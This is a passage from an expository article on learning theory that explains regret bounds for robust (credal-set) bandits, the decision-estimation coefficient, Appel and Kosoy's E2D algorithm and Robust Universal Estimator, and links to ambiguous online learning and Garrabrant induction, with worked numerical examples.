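This calculation leaves out the theorem's constants and logarithms. It also depends on which version of the theorem one uses. Appel and Kosoy quote the earlier result with an exponent of ½ on $D_W$, while the journal paper has 5/6. Both are correct, for different settings. The journal paper's theorem covers outcome sets of any convex shape. To control the noise in every direction at once, its proof replaces the norm on the outcomes with a simpler one, which introduces a factor of up to $D_W^{5/6}$. The thesis also has a theorem for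 finitely many outcomes, which avoids this step and gives $\sqrt{D_W}$ with an extra logarithmic factor. Appel and Kosoy assume finitely many outcomes, so this is presumably the version they meant.

The medical example has eight possible outcomes, so the second theorem applies to it. Because that theorem states all its constants, the full bound can be calculated.

| Version of the bound | Coefficient of √T | Rounds before it says anything |
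|---|---|---|
| Exponent 5/6, constants and logarithms dropped | 4,600 | 21 million |
| Exponent ½, constants and logarithms dropped | 2,700 | 7 million |
| Finite-outcome theorem in full | 8.6 million | 70 trillion |

IUCB may learn far faster than this in practice, since an upper bound doesn't show that the agent ever does so badly. A thousand observations are normally enough to estimate a probability to within a few percentage points, and the doctor needs only five. So most of the 70 trillion rounds probably come from the method of proof, not the difficulty of the problem. The theorem does establish that regret grows at most like √T however nature behaves, and that adding more medicines to the doctor's list doesn't change the bound.

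### When regret grows only like log T

The √T rate isn't always the best that IUCB can do. Suppose a false hypothesis promises at least as much as the true one, but its favourite arm is in fact a mistake. Nature can string the agent along if the two hypotheses share a possible mean for that arm, or have possible means that are very close together. The thesis defines the *gap* g as the smallest distance between the two sets of means in any such pair. If g is positive, nature has to reveal the mistake, and the regret of IUCB is at most of order

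$$\frac{R^2 D_Z^4 D_W^{5/3}}{S^2\, g}\,\log T.$$

The city's gap is zero because its best light settings can shift gradually as the totals change, so two arbitrarily close hypotheses can disagree about the best arm. A positive gap arises more naturally when the agent plays a game whose payoff table comes from a short list. Exp3 has no such logarithmic guarantee, so IUCB has the better bound in the long run, even though the game has finitely many moves. The coefficient in IUCB's bound is again very large. When each player has three moves, it is about 250,000 divided by the gap, before constants and further logarithms.

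## What decides how fast a general class can be learned?

IUCB works only for linear equations, and proving a separate theorem for every other kind of hypothesis would be a lot of work. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a single quantity that limits how fast an agent can learn any class of ordinary hypotheses, which fix every probability. Appel and Kosoy later adapted the coefficient to credal sets.

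### The regret an agent must risk

At any time, the agent has an estimate of what each action leads to. Some hypotheses are so close to this estimate that the agent can't distinguish them from it using its observations, and one of them may be true. The agent can choose actions that would get high reward under all of these hypotheses, or actions that would help distinguish between them. The coefficient is the regret per round that the agent still risks when it balances these two aims as well as possible.

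The theory measures closeness by the squared *Hellinger distance* between two distributions,

$$D^2(\mu,\nu) = 1 - \sum_{o}\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time, it is about 0.005. Telling two distributions apart takes roughly 1/D² observations, which is about 200 tosses for these coins.

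Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, define the coefficient of a class $\mathcal{H}$ around an estimate $\overline{M}$ as

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\overline{M}) = \min_{p}\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{H}}\left\{\max_{a} f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a)\big] \;\middle|\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\overline{M}(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

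The agent chooses p, which gives each action a probability. The maximum is then the highest regret under any hypothesis that satisfies the condition on the right, which limits the average squared distance from the estimate to ε² per round. For an agent with T rounds, the relevant ε² is about 1/T, because squared distances of that size add up to only about 1 by the end.

Consider a bandit with 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, where the agent estimates that every arm pays with probability 0.5 and pulls all arms equally often. Under a rival hypothesis, one arm pays with probability 0.5 + Δ. The squared distance for that arm is about Δ²/2, but the agent pulls it only once in 50 rounds, so the average is Δ²/100. With ε² = 0.0001, the agent can rule out the rival only if Δ is greater than about 0.1. This is plausible because 200 pulls per arm are barely enough to find one arm that pays 0.6 among 49 that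 pay 0.5. The agent therefore risks a regret of about 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total. With n arms, the coefficient is about ε√(2n), which gives a total regret of order √(nT), the best possible rate for bandits.

Foster and colleagues recovered many other known lower bounds this way, including those for small MDPs. The method isn't always exact. For linear bandits in d dimensions, it gives a lower bound of √(dT), but the best possible regret is of order d√T.

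The 2023 paper proved a lower and an upper bound on regret for every class. Up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound is T times the coefficient at ε = 1/√T. The upper bound has the same form but a larger ε, which depends on how hard the class is to estimate.

### A one-way distance

With credal sets, the distance from the estimate to a hypothesis can differ from the distance from the hypothesis to the estimate. Suppose the estimate is that a coin is fair, and a hypothesis allows any probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. Even if the hypothesis is true, the coin may be fair on every toss, so no number of fair-looking tosses can refute it. If instead the estimate is the range and the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, a coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time fits the estimate, but 200 tosses would count heavily against the hypothesis.

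Appel and Kosoy define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi} D(\mu,\nu).$$

This is the largest distance from any distribution in Ψ to its nearest neighbour in Φ. The distance from the fair coin to the range is 0, and the distance from the range to the fair coin is √0.005, or about 0.07. The coefficient uses the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis because the relevant question is whether nature could produce the estimated behaviour while obeying the hypothesis.

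Appel and Kosoy prove that the worst estimate, the one with the highest coefficient, can always be an ordinary environment rather than a credal set. Replacing each set in an estimate with its member that has the lowest expected reward keeps the estimated rewards the same and doesn't increase the distances to the hypotheses, so at least as many hypotheses remain under consideration.

### Regret against the estimate

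The classical formula compares the maximin value of M with $f^M(a)$, the expected reward of the agent's action under M. Under a credal hypothesis, $f^M(a)$ is only the worst-case expected reward. In the earlier two-armed example, A gives a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and B with probability 0.5. The classical formula would assign a regret of 0.2 to every pull of A, even while A was giving a reward with probability 0.9.

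Appel and Kosoy use the estimated reward $f^{\overline{M}}(a)$ instead. If the estimate for A is 0.9, the regret of a pull is −0.4, which matches the agent's gain over the maximin value. But an estimate that is too high can hide real losses, so they also have to limit how far the estimated rewards exceed the real ones.

### A soft cutoff

The 2023 formula ignores any hypothesis beyond the distance ε. The algorithm built on it didn't generalise well to credal sets, mainly because Appel and Kosoy could prove no regret guarantee for hypotheses outside the cutoff. They therefore count distant hypotheses at a reduced weight. Their *fuzzy* coefficient is

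$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\overline{M}) = \min_{p}\,\max_{w}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\Big[\max_{a'} f^M(a') - f^{\overline{M}}(a)\Big] \;\middle|\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[D^2(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\right\},$$

where w assigns weights to the hypotheses that add up to at most 1. A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of one half, and one at 100ε² can have a weight of one hundredth.

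The two-armed example shows how much reward this loses. Suppose the class again includes the narrower hypothesis that A gives a reward with probability 0.6 to 0.9, and the estimate for A is 0.4. The estimate is outside that range, but if the narrower hypothesis is true, an agent that always plays B falls 0.1 per round short of the maximin value. So the agent should pull A now and then to check, although each pull loses about 0.1 if the estimate is right.

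Let ε² = 0.0001. With a hard cutoff, pulling A in 0.5 percent of rounds would be enough to put the narrower hypothesis out of range, and the coefficient at this estimate would be 0.0005. With the soft cutoff, that hypothesis still counts a little however often the agent pulls A. The best balance is to pull A in about 7 percent of rounds, which gives a coefficient of about 0.014, or 28 times as high.

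The fuzzy coefficient is closely related to the original one from 2021, which has no cutoff and instead subtracts γ times the squared distance from the regret. (This γ is a price on information and has nothing to do with discounting.) Write $\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma$ for the 2021 coefficient with the one-way distance and the estimated rewards. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for compact classes,

$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\overline{M}) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\left(\max\big(\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(\mathcal{H},\overline{M}),\,0\big) + \gamma\varepsilon^2\right).$$

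Foster and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for ordinary hypotheses, the hard cutoff never gives a higher value than this kind of formula and can give a lower one. Using the soft cutoff therefore loses some precision in exchange for an algorithm that works with credal sets.

### The E2D algorithm

That algorithm is a version of *E2D*, short for "estimations to decisions", which also comes from the 2021 paper. It relies on an estimator, a separate procedure that turns the history into an estimate for each round. Two numbers measure the estimator's quality:

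- The *inaccuracy bound* β limits the total squared distance, over T rounds, from the estimates to any true hypothesis.
- The *overestimation bound* α limits the total amount by which the estimated rewards exceed the real ones. (Appel and Kosoy call it an optimism bound.)

Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the classical theory, low inaccuracy implies low overestimation, but with credal sets it doesn't. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm. If the arm's actual reward is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9, the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero, yet the estimate is 0.1 too high in every round.

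Each round of E2D has four steps.

1. Get an estimate from the estimator.
2. Find the action probabilities that achieve the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for this estimate, with ε² = β/T.
3. Draw an action from these probabilities and observe the result.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the estimates so far exceeds β.

Let $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$ be the coefficient for the worst possible estimate. Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that, for every hypothesis M in the class,

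$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathrm{E2D},M,T) \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The proof splits the agent's shortfall in each round into two parts. The first is the estimated reward minus the real reward, which adds up to at most α. The second is the maximin value minus the estimated reward. To bound the second part, let d be the average squared distance from the round's estimate to M. If d is at most ε², then M can have full weight in the fuzzy coefficient, so the second part is at most the coefficient. If d is larger, M can have weight ε²/d, so the second part is at most d/ε² times the coefficient.

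In both cases it is at most 1 + d/ε² times the coefficient. The distances d add up to at most β = Tε², so the sum over all rounds is at most T + T = 2T times the coefficient. Each of the estimator's two guarantees fails with probability at most δ, and a failure adds at most T to the regret, which gives the 2Tδ term.

For any class of hypotheses on n arms, with or without credal sets, the fuzzy coefficient is at most ε√(2n). The agent can stay within this limit by pulling an arm less often the further its estimated reward falls below the highest estimate. Suppose there are 10 arms, 1,000 hypotheses and a million rounds, and δ is one in a million. Appel and Kosoy's estimator then has a β of about 21 and an α of about 6,900. The coefficient is at most 0.021, and the regret bound is about 48,000, or 0.048 per round.

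Exp3 has a better guarantee for 10 arms, but E2D also works for classes with too many arms to try. For Kosoy's linear constraints, the fuzzy coefficient is at most of order

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{S}+1\right) R\,\sqrt{D_W D_Z}\;\varepsilon\,\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Estimation contributes another factor of √$D_Z$, because β is proportional to $D_Z$ and ε is proportional to √β. The two factors multiply to $D_Z$, which improves on IUCB's $D_Z^2$.

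A different extension of the coefficient lets nature switch between ordinary hypotheses from round to round. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Foster and others with the main result, that one has to apply the coefficient to the convex hull of the class, which is the class together with all mixtures of its members. That theory uses hindsight regret, so it can't avoid exponentially slow learning on the combination lock.

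### A limit on every learner

A high coefficient might show only that E2D does badly on a class, and some cleverer algorithm might do better. Appel and Kosoy therefore also prove a lower bound. Suppose that, as ε goes to zero, the coefficient shrinks more slowly than ε^p for some p between 0 and 1. Then every policy has, on some hypothesis in the class, a regret of at least order

$$T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^f_{\varepsilon'}(\mathcal{H}), \qquad \varepsilon' = \left(\frac{1}{T\ln T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2(1-p)}}.$$

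The proof starts from the worst estimate for ε′ and treats it as a real environment. For each hypothesis near it, nature can imitate this environment as closely as the hypothesis allows. The policy's observations then differ little from those the environment would produce, so it chooses nearly the same actions whichever of these hypotheses is true. Under at least one of them, it loses nearly as much as the coefficient predicts.

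But the imitation isn't perfect, and over T rounds the small differences add an error of order ε′√(T ln T) to the predicted loss per round. This error must stay smaller than the loss itself, so the proof requires an ε′ well below 1/√T. A smaller ε′ also lowers the coefficient, which weakens the bound. The next table compares the two bounds, ignoring logarithms and estimation error.

| The coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound (E2D) | Lower bound (any learner) |
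|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |
| ε^(1/10) | T^(19/20) | T^(17/18) |

If the coefficient shrinks like ε^(1/2), the best possible regret after a million rounds could be between about 1,000 and 32,000. The gap narrows for harder classes, where the exponents in the lower and upper bounds both approach 1.

The lower bound doesn't apply in the top row, which includes bandits and, up to a logarithm, the linear constraints. For a family of linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak instead get a lower bound of order √T from a special case, the ordinary linear bandit, for which that bound was already known.

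### What the coefficient decides

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some policy, which may depend on T, has regret of order T^p on every hypothesis in the class, for some p below 1. This is stricter than learnability in the limit because the same rate must hold for all the hypotheses, which rules out the farmer's wells.

Two corollaries connect this definition to the coefficient. First, E2D learns the class if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the class has an estimator whose α and β both grow no faster than T^s for some s below 1. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like ε^p and β grows like T^s, the first term of Theorem 1 is of order T^(1−p(1−s)/2). Second, if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm has regret of order T^q for any q below 1.

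So when a good estimator exists, the coefficient determines whether any exponent below 1 is possible, but not which exponent is best. A class for which no exponent below 1 is possible may still be learnable, but more slowly. For example, suppose the coefficient is 1/ln(1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. If we ignore estimation error, E2D's regret per round is then at most about 4/ln T. This bound goes to zero, but it is still about 0.1 after 10^17 rounds.

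The condition about estimation is essential. Suppose a dealer draws cards at random from a deck in which each card has "yes" or "no" on its back. Before each draw, the agent guesses the back of every card in the deck. After the draw, it sees the back of the drawn card and earns 1 if its guess for that card was right. The class has one hypothesis for each way of marking the deck. If the deck is infinite and no card ever comes up twice, no agent can expect to earn more than ½ per round on every hypothesis, so the class isn't learnable.

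Yet the fuzzy coefficient is at most 2ε², which shrinks even faster than for bandits. The agent expects to guess wrong only where its estimate is unsure or mistaken, and in those places the back of the card is informative. But from each card the agent learns about only that card, out of infinitely many, and the coefficient doesn't account for this. The difficulty appears in β, which grows in proportion to T for any estimator. With a finite deck of N cards, β is only about 0.7N, and the agent can learn the deck once T is much larger than N.

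Hard estimation doesn't always prevent learning. If the agent in the infinite card game also had an action that always gave a reward of 1, it could take that action every time and have no regret. The coefficient would still be small and β would still grow in proportion to T. So the two corollaries don't determine whether learning is possible for classes with a small coefficient and no good estimator. For ordinary hypotheses, the role of estimation is also the one gap that Foster and colleagues left open in 2023.

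Theorem 1 offers a partial way around the problem because it also holds for measures of inaccuracy other than the Hellinger distance. Appel and Kosoy use another measure for robust MDPs, where the full class is too large to estimate. Their lower bound holds only for the Hellinger distance.

### Three rates for ambiguous predictions

The possible rates are known exactly in a simpler setting, prediction without actions or probabilities, which Kosoy (2025) studied in *Ambiguous Online Learning*. In each round, the learner sees a situation, predicts a set of labels and then sees one label. A hypothesis maps each situation to the set of labels that can occur in it. In one of her examples, the learner reads a Python file one character at a time. If the file starts with "2=", the next character must be another "=". After "2==", the next character can be a digit or a letter but not "#".

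A prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Leaving out the label that appears is an *overconfidence* mistake. Including a label that the true hypothesis rules out is an *underconfidence* mistake, which the learner may never discover because that label never appears.

Kosoy proved that, if there are finitely many possible labels, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over T rounds either stays below a constant, grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, or equals T. In ordinary prediction, where each hypothesis allows only one label per situation, it either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T.

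One of her examples of the √T rate amounts to this game. Of infinitely many numbered coins, exactly one has heads on both sides. In each round, nature chooses a coin and, unless it is the two-headed one, also chooses which side comes up. The correct prediction for the two-headed coin is "heads". For any other coin, "heads or tails" is always correct, and "heads" is correct only if heads comes up.

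Suppose T = 10,000. The learner can predict "heads or tails" for every coin until some coin has come up heads 100 times without tails, and then predict "heads" for that coin until it shows tails. It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all on the two-headed coin. Before each overconfidence mistake, an ordinary coin must come up heads 100 times, which can happen at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. The learner therefore makes at most 200 mistakes, or 2√T in general. With n coins instead of infinitely many, a learner can limit itself to n − 1 mistakes, however long the game lasts.

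Kosoy also showed why the number of mistakes nature can force in T rounds either stays below a constant or grows at least as fast as √T. If nature can force a learner to make N² mistakes, however long that takes, then it can force N mistakes within N² rounds. So if there is no limit on the number of mistakes nature can force, it can force at least about √T of them in T rounds.

In the version of the paper published at the Conference on Learning Theory, Kosoy (2026) states the result in terms of two quantities. AL is the largest number of mistakes that nature can force in this game. L is the largest number it could force if the learner saw the whole set of possible labels after each round. The optimal number of mistakes is bounded if both are finite, of order √T if only L is finite, and proportional to T if both are infinite. In the coin game, L is 1, because a learner that saw the full sets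 could predict "heads or tails" for every new coin and would be wrong only the first time the two-headed coin came up.

The same three rates occur in an older problem called *apple tasting*, in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 and gets feedback only when it predicts 1. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem has an ambiguous version with exactly the same optimal number of mistakes.

These results don't translate directly into regret bounds. An agent with low maximin regret can be vague about anything that doesn't affect its reward, but in this setting any impossible label in the prediction counts as a mistake. Kosoy's questions for further study include the combined problem, in which each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over labels.

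In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026), the learner gives a single answer, which only has to be one of the acceptable ones. Kosoy and Pathak regard this kind of setting as conceptually similar to robust bandits, because the learner competes with someone who knows which answers are acceptable but not which one nature will pick. Pour and colleagues also consider the case where no hypothesis in the class is correct. In that case, they compare the learner's mistakes with the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis gives the wrong set of answers.

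The speed of learning can depend on the feedback the learner gets. For one class with only three hypotheses, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, if the learner sees just one acceptable answer after each round. If it also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithms. If it sees the whole set of acceptable answers, regret on the same class stays below a constant.

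## How can the agent form estimates when nature may change its behaviour?

In every round, E2D needs an estimate of what each action leads to. Its regret bound depends on two totals: how far the estimates lie from any true hypothesis, and how far the estimated rewards exceed the real ones. The estimator has to keep both small even if nature changes its behaviour partway through, or changes it in response to the estimates.

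Averaging past outcomes doesn't achieve this. Suppose an arm pays 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and nothing in the next 5,000, and the agent pulls it throughout. The average is right during the first half, but then it falls slowly and is still 0.5 at the end. Over the second half, it overestimates the reward by a total of about 3,470. Making both halves 100 times as long would make this total 100 times as large, so it grows in proportion to T, as Appel and Kosoy warn it can. The agent also earned a large surplus in the first half, which is why a simple averaging rule can still learn a bandit with a few arms, but surpluses don't lower E2D's bound. Averaging only the last 100 outcomes would react faster, but the estimates would stay noisy, so their total inaccuracy would also grow in proportion to T.

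Bayes' rule has a different problem, because it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest observation, and a credal set gives only a range. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If we always use the top of the range, the hypothesis gets 0.6 for both heads and tails, so its weight grows by 20 percent relative to the fair-coin hypothesis with every toss, even if the coin is fair. If we always use the bottom, its relative weight shrinks by 20 percent with every toss, even if the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Choosing one probability in between would turn the credal set into an ordinary hypothesis, which nature could then violate.

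Low inaccuracy isn't enough either. In the earlier example, a hypothesis guarantees 0.7, the agent receives 0.8 each round, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The inaccuracy is zero, but the overestimation adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

### A market in which hypotheses bet

Appel and Kosoy's solution is the *Robust Universal Estimator* (RUE), which simulates a prediction market. In a prediction market, people bet on an event and the odds serve as an estimate of its probability. The wealth of RUE's simulated bettors always adds up to 1.

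- Each hypothesis has a bettor, which bets against any estimate outside the hypothesis's credal set. These bettors start with half the wealth, divided equally.
- A *pessimistic bettor* bets that the reward will be lower than the estimate. It starts with almost all of the other half.
- A *uniform bettor*, with a tiny amount of wealth, treats all observations as equally likely. It prevents the estimate from giving any observation a probability of zero, which would later mean dividing by zero.

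Let $w_M$ be the wealth of the bettor for M, and $w_P$ that of the pessimistic bettor. Each round then has three steps.

1. For each action a, RUE chooses as its estimate $\overline{M}(a)$ the distribution μ that minimises
$$\sum_{M} w_M \cdot 2D^2(\mu \to M(a)) \;+\; w_P \cdot \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$
where the sum includes the uniform bettor and κ is a small number that sets the size of the pessimistic bets.
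2. The agent acts and observes o. RUE multiplies the wealth of each hypothesis's bettor by
$$G_M = \sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\overline{M}(a)(o)}} + D^2(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a)),$$
where ν is the distribution in M(a) closest to the estimate. The uniform bettor follows the same rule.
3. RUE multiplies the wealth of the pessimistic bettor by 1 + κ × (estimated reward − actual reward).

The first formula pulls the estimate towards each credal set in proportion to the bettor's wealth, and slightly towards lower rewards. If the estimate is already in M(a), then ν equals the estimate and $G_M$ is 1, whatever the outcome. A hypothesis therefore doesn't gain or lose weight over matters it leaves open, which avoids the difficulty with Bayes' rule.

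For example, suppose that an arm pays either 1 or nothing, and that two bettors each hold half the wealth. One represents the hypothesis that the arm pays with probability at least 0.7, and the other that it pays with probability at most 0.3. By symmetry, the estimate is 0.5. If the arm pays, RUE multiplies the first bettor's wealth by 1.204 and the second's by 0.796, so their total wealth stays the same, and the next estimate is 0.54. If the arm doesn't pay, the multipliers are swapped.

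The gains and losses cancel with any number of bettors. At the minimum in step 1, shifting a little probability towards any single observation leaves the sum unchanged, to first order. Appel and Kosoy show that this condition means total wealth stays the same if that observation occurs. RUE therefore guarantees in advance that no outcome will create wealth.

### Why both errors stay small

Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and M is true. The bettor for M starts with 1/2,000 of the wealth and can never own more than all of it, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2,000. But this bettor has favourable odds whenever the estimate lies outside M's credal set, so the estimates can't be far from M for long. In the example, the first bettor's expected multiplier is 1.08 if the arm gives a reward with probability 0.7, and 1.12 if the probability is 0.8.

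Nature can't avoid this by picking an unhelpful distribution. The proof uses the expected value of $1/G_M$, which is highest when nature picks ν, the allowed distribution closest to the estimate. Credal sets are convex, so the straight path from ν to any other distribution in M(a) stays inside M(a), and moving along it can't bring nature closer to the estimate. Let $d_t$ be the expected squared distance from the estimate to M in round t. Even in the worst case, the expected value of $1/G_M$ is at most $1-d_t$.

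The bettor can still be unlucky. A standard inequality, due to Markov, limits how unlucky. With probability at least 1 − δ, its wealth grows over T rounds by a factor of at least δ times $e^{d_1+\dots+d_T}$. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ hypotheses, the factor can't exceed $2|\mathcal{H}|$, so

$$d_1 + \dots + d_T \le \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The pessimistic bettor limits overestimation in a similar way. It starts with about half the wealth, so it can at most double its money. Let E be the total estimated reward for the actions taken minus the total reward received. The logarithm of the bettor's wealth rises by at least κE − κ²T, and it can't rise by more than ln 2, so

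$$E \le \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa} + \kappa T.$$

Small bets make money too slowly to give a tight limit, but large bets expose the bettor to random losses. The best compromise is κ = √(ln 2/T), which makes the right-hand side 2√(T ln 2). A further term accounts for the difference between the rewards the agent received and their expected values.

Together, these arguments give Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 2. For any finite class, RUE has an inaccuracy bound β and an overestimation bound α with

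$$\beta \le \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad \alpha \le \sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

Each bound fails with probability at most δ. The bound on α assumes at least three rounds and leaves out the uniform bettor's tiny share. With δ = 0.01, the theorem gives the following numbers.

| Hypotheses | Rounds | Total inaccuracy, at most | Total overestimation, at most |
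|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 12.2 | 470 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 19.1 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 4,700 |

In the first row, the average squared distance is at most 0.0012 per round, about the squared distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55 percent of the time. The average overestimation is at most 0.047 per round, or 470 over 10,000 rounds. About 167 of this total comes from the market, and 303 is the allowance for chance. An estimate that was 0.1 too high in every round would exceed the limit, with a total of 1,000, and so would the slow average in the first example, with 3,470.

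Total inaccuracy doesn't grow with T, and Appel and Kosoy note that the bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses. Reserving half the wealth for the pessimistic bettor adds only ln 2, or about 0.7. So allowing nature to change its behaviour barely reduces accuracy, at least by this measure, though the estimator now needs a separate safeguard against high estimates.

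That safeguard holds even if every hypothesis in the class is false, because the argument about the pessimistic bettor uses only the rewards and the conservation of wealth. The limit on inaccuracy does need a true hypothesis, because only a bettor who bets on a true hypothesis is sure to have favourable odds.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

RUE can't divide half its wealth equally among infinitely many bettors. The usual remedy is a finite *cover*, a list of hypotheses such that every member of the class is within a distance ε of one on the list, for every action. The length of the shortest such list is the *covering number*, $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},\varepsilon)$. Here the distance has to be small in both directions, from each credal set to the other.

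A hypothesis on the list may be false even if it is close to a true one. Suppose an arm pays with probability at least 0.702, and the nearest entry on the list is "at least 0.705". Nature can keep the probability at 0.702 forever, and the bettor for that entry may then lose money. Appel and Kosoy therefore widen each listed hypothesis to include every distribution within ε of its credal sets. Here, widening might lower the limit to about 0.70, which would make the entry true. The true hypothesis's credal sets always lie inside the widened version of a neighbour, so Theorem 2 applies to the widened list. Widening isn't possible in the classical theory, where a hypothesis must fix every probability.

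Widening makes the hypotheses vaguer, so an estimate that fits a widened hypothesis may miss the original by up to 2ε. For a finite set of possible observations, this gives

$$\beta \le \min_{\varepsilon>0}\left(2\ln\frac{2\,\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},\varepsilon)}{\delta} + 8T\varepsilon^2\right),$$

while the bound on overestimation stays the same. A fine cover needs more bettors, and a coarse one makes the second term large.

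One infinite class contains the hypothesis "the arm pays with probability at least p" for every p from 0 to 1. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the best ε is about 0.0035, and a list of 158 widened hypotheses is enough. The total inaccuracy is then at most about 22. With 100 times as many rounds, the list is 10 times as long, but the bound rises by only 4.6.

In general, if a class has D unknown parameters and its hypotheses change smoothly with them, the covering number grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to D. The total inaccuracy then grows like D log T. Some classes have no useful finite cover. In the card game with an infinite deck, for example, any two different ways of marking the deck disagree completely about at least one card, so no finite list of markings can approximate them all.

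### A better bound for linear constraints

Kosoy's linear constraints do have a manageable cover. With $D_Z$ the parameter dimension, $D_W$ the number of equations, and R and S the condition number and the sine, Appel and Kosoy prove that

$$\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},\varepsilon) \le \left(\frac{4\left(\frac{1}{S}+1\right)R\,D_Z}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right)^{D_Z}.$$

The logarithm turns the exponent $D_Z$ into a factor, so β is of order $D_Z \log T$. Together with the limit on the fuzzy coefficient, this keeps E2D's regret, up to constants and logarithms, to at most

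$$D_Z\left(\frac{1}{S}+1\right)R\,\sqrt{D_W T}.$$

Appel and Kosoy quote IUCB's bound in the same form, but with $D_Z^2$ in place of $D_Z$.

For the doctor who adjusts several medicines, $D_Z$ = 10, $D_W$ = 5, S = 1 and R = 12. The coefficient of √T is then

$$10 \times 2 \times 12 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 540,$$

compared with about 5,400 for IUCB. (The earlier figure of 2,700 for IUCB used 1/S in place of 1/S + 1.) The new bound becomes informative after about 290,000 rounds instead of 29 million, but at one prescription a month that is still 24,000 years.

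These figures leave out constants and logarithms, all of which Appel and Kosoy state for their bound. With δ = 1/√T, their full bound falls below T after about 2.6 trillion rounds, compared with 70 trillion for the full version of the earlier theorem. The new bound is therefore still an improvement when the constants are included, but it is far too weak to be useful to a doctor.

The estimator would also be impossible to run in this form, because the covering bound allows for nearly 10^86 bettors for a million rounds. Appel and Kosoy's result concerns only how much an agent must observe, not how much it must compute.

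### The link to Garrabrant induction

The idea of a market that no bettor can beat comes partly from the study of uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone whose probabilities obey the usual laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposed *logical induction*, also known as Garrabrant induction, to describe more realistic reasoners.

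A logical inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement, which is worth $1 if the statement is true. It revises the prices as a theorem prover produces more proofs. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer program can meet this requirement. One consequence is that every price must converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high.

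*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) adapts the method to predicting observations, using convex sets of distributions as hypotheses. In one example, a sensor with three possible readings gives a uniformly random one 30 percent of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the sensor is measuring, and a forecaster can learn this without a model of the process behind it. Kosoy proved that for any countable class of hypotheses, some forecaster's predictions almost surely converge to every true hypothesis in the class, even if nature responds to the forecasts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The forecaster takes no actions and receives no rewards, so it doesn't need a pessimistic bettor.

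Appel and Kosoy say that both papers, and earlier work on *defensive forecasting*, inspired RUE. They see their result as closely connecting infra-Bayesian theory with Garrabrant induction, because E2D forms its beliefs in a market and uses them to choose actions with good guarantees.

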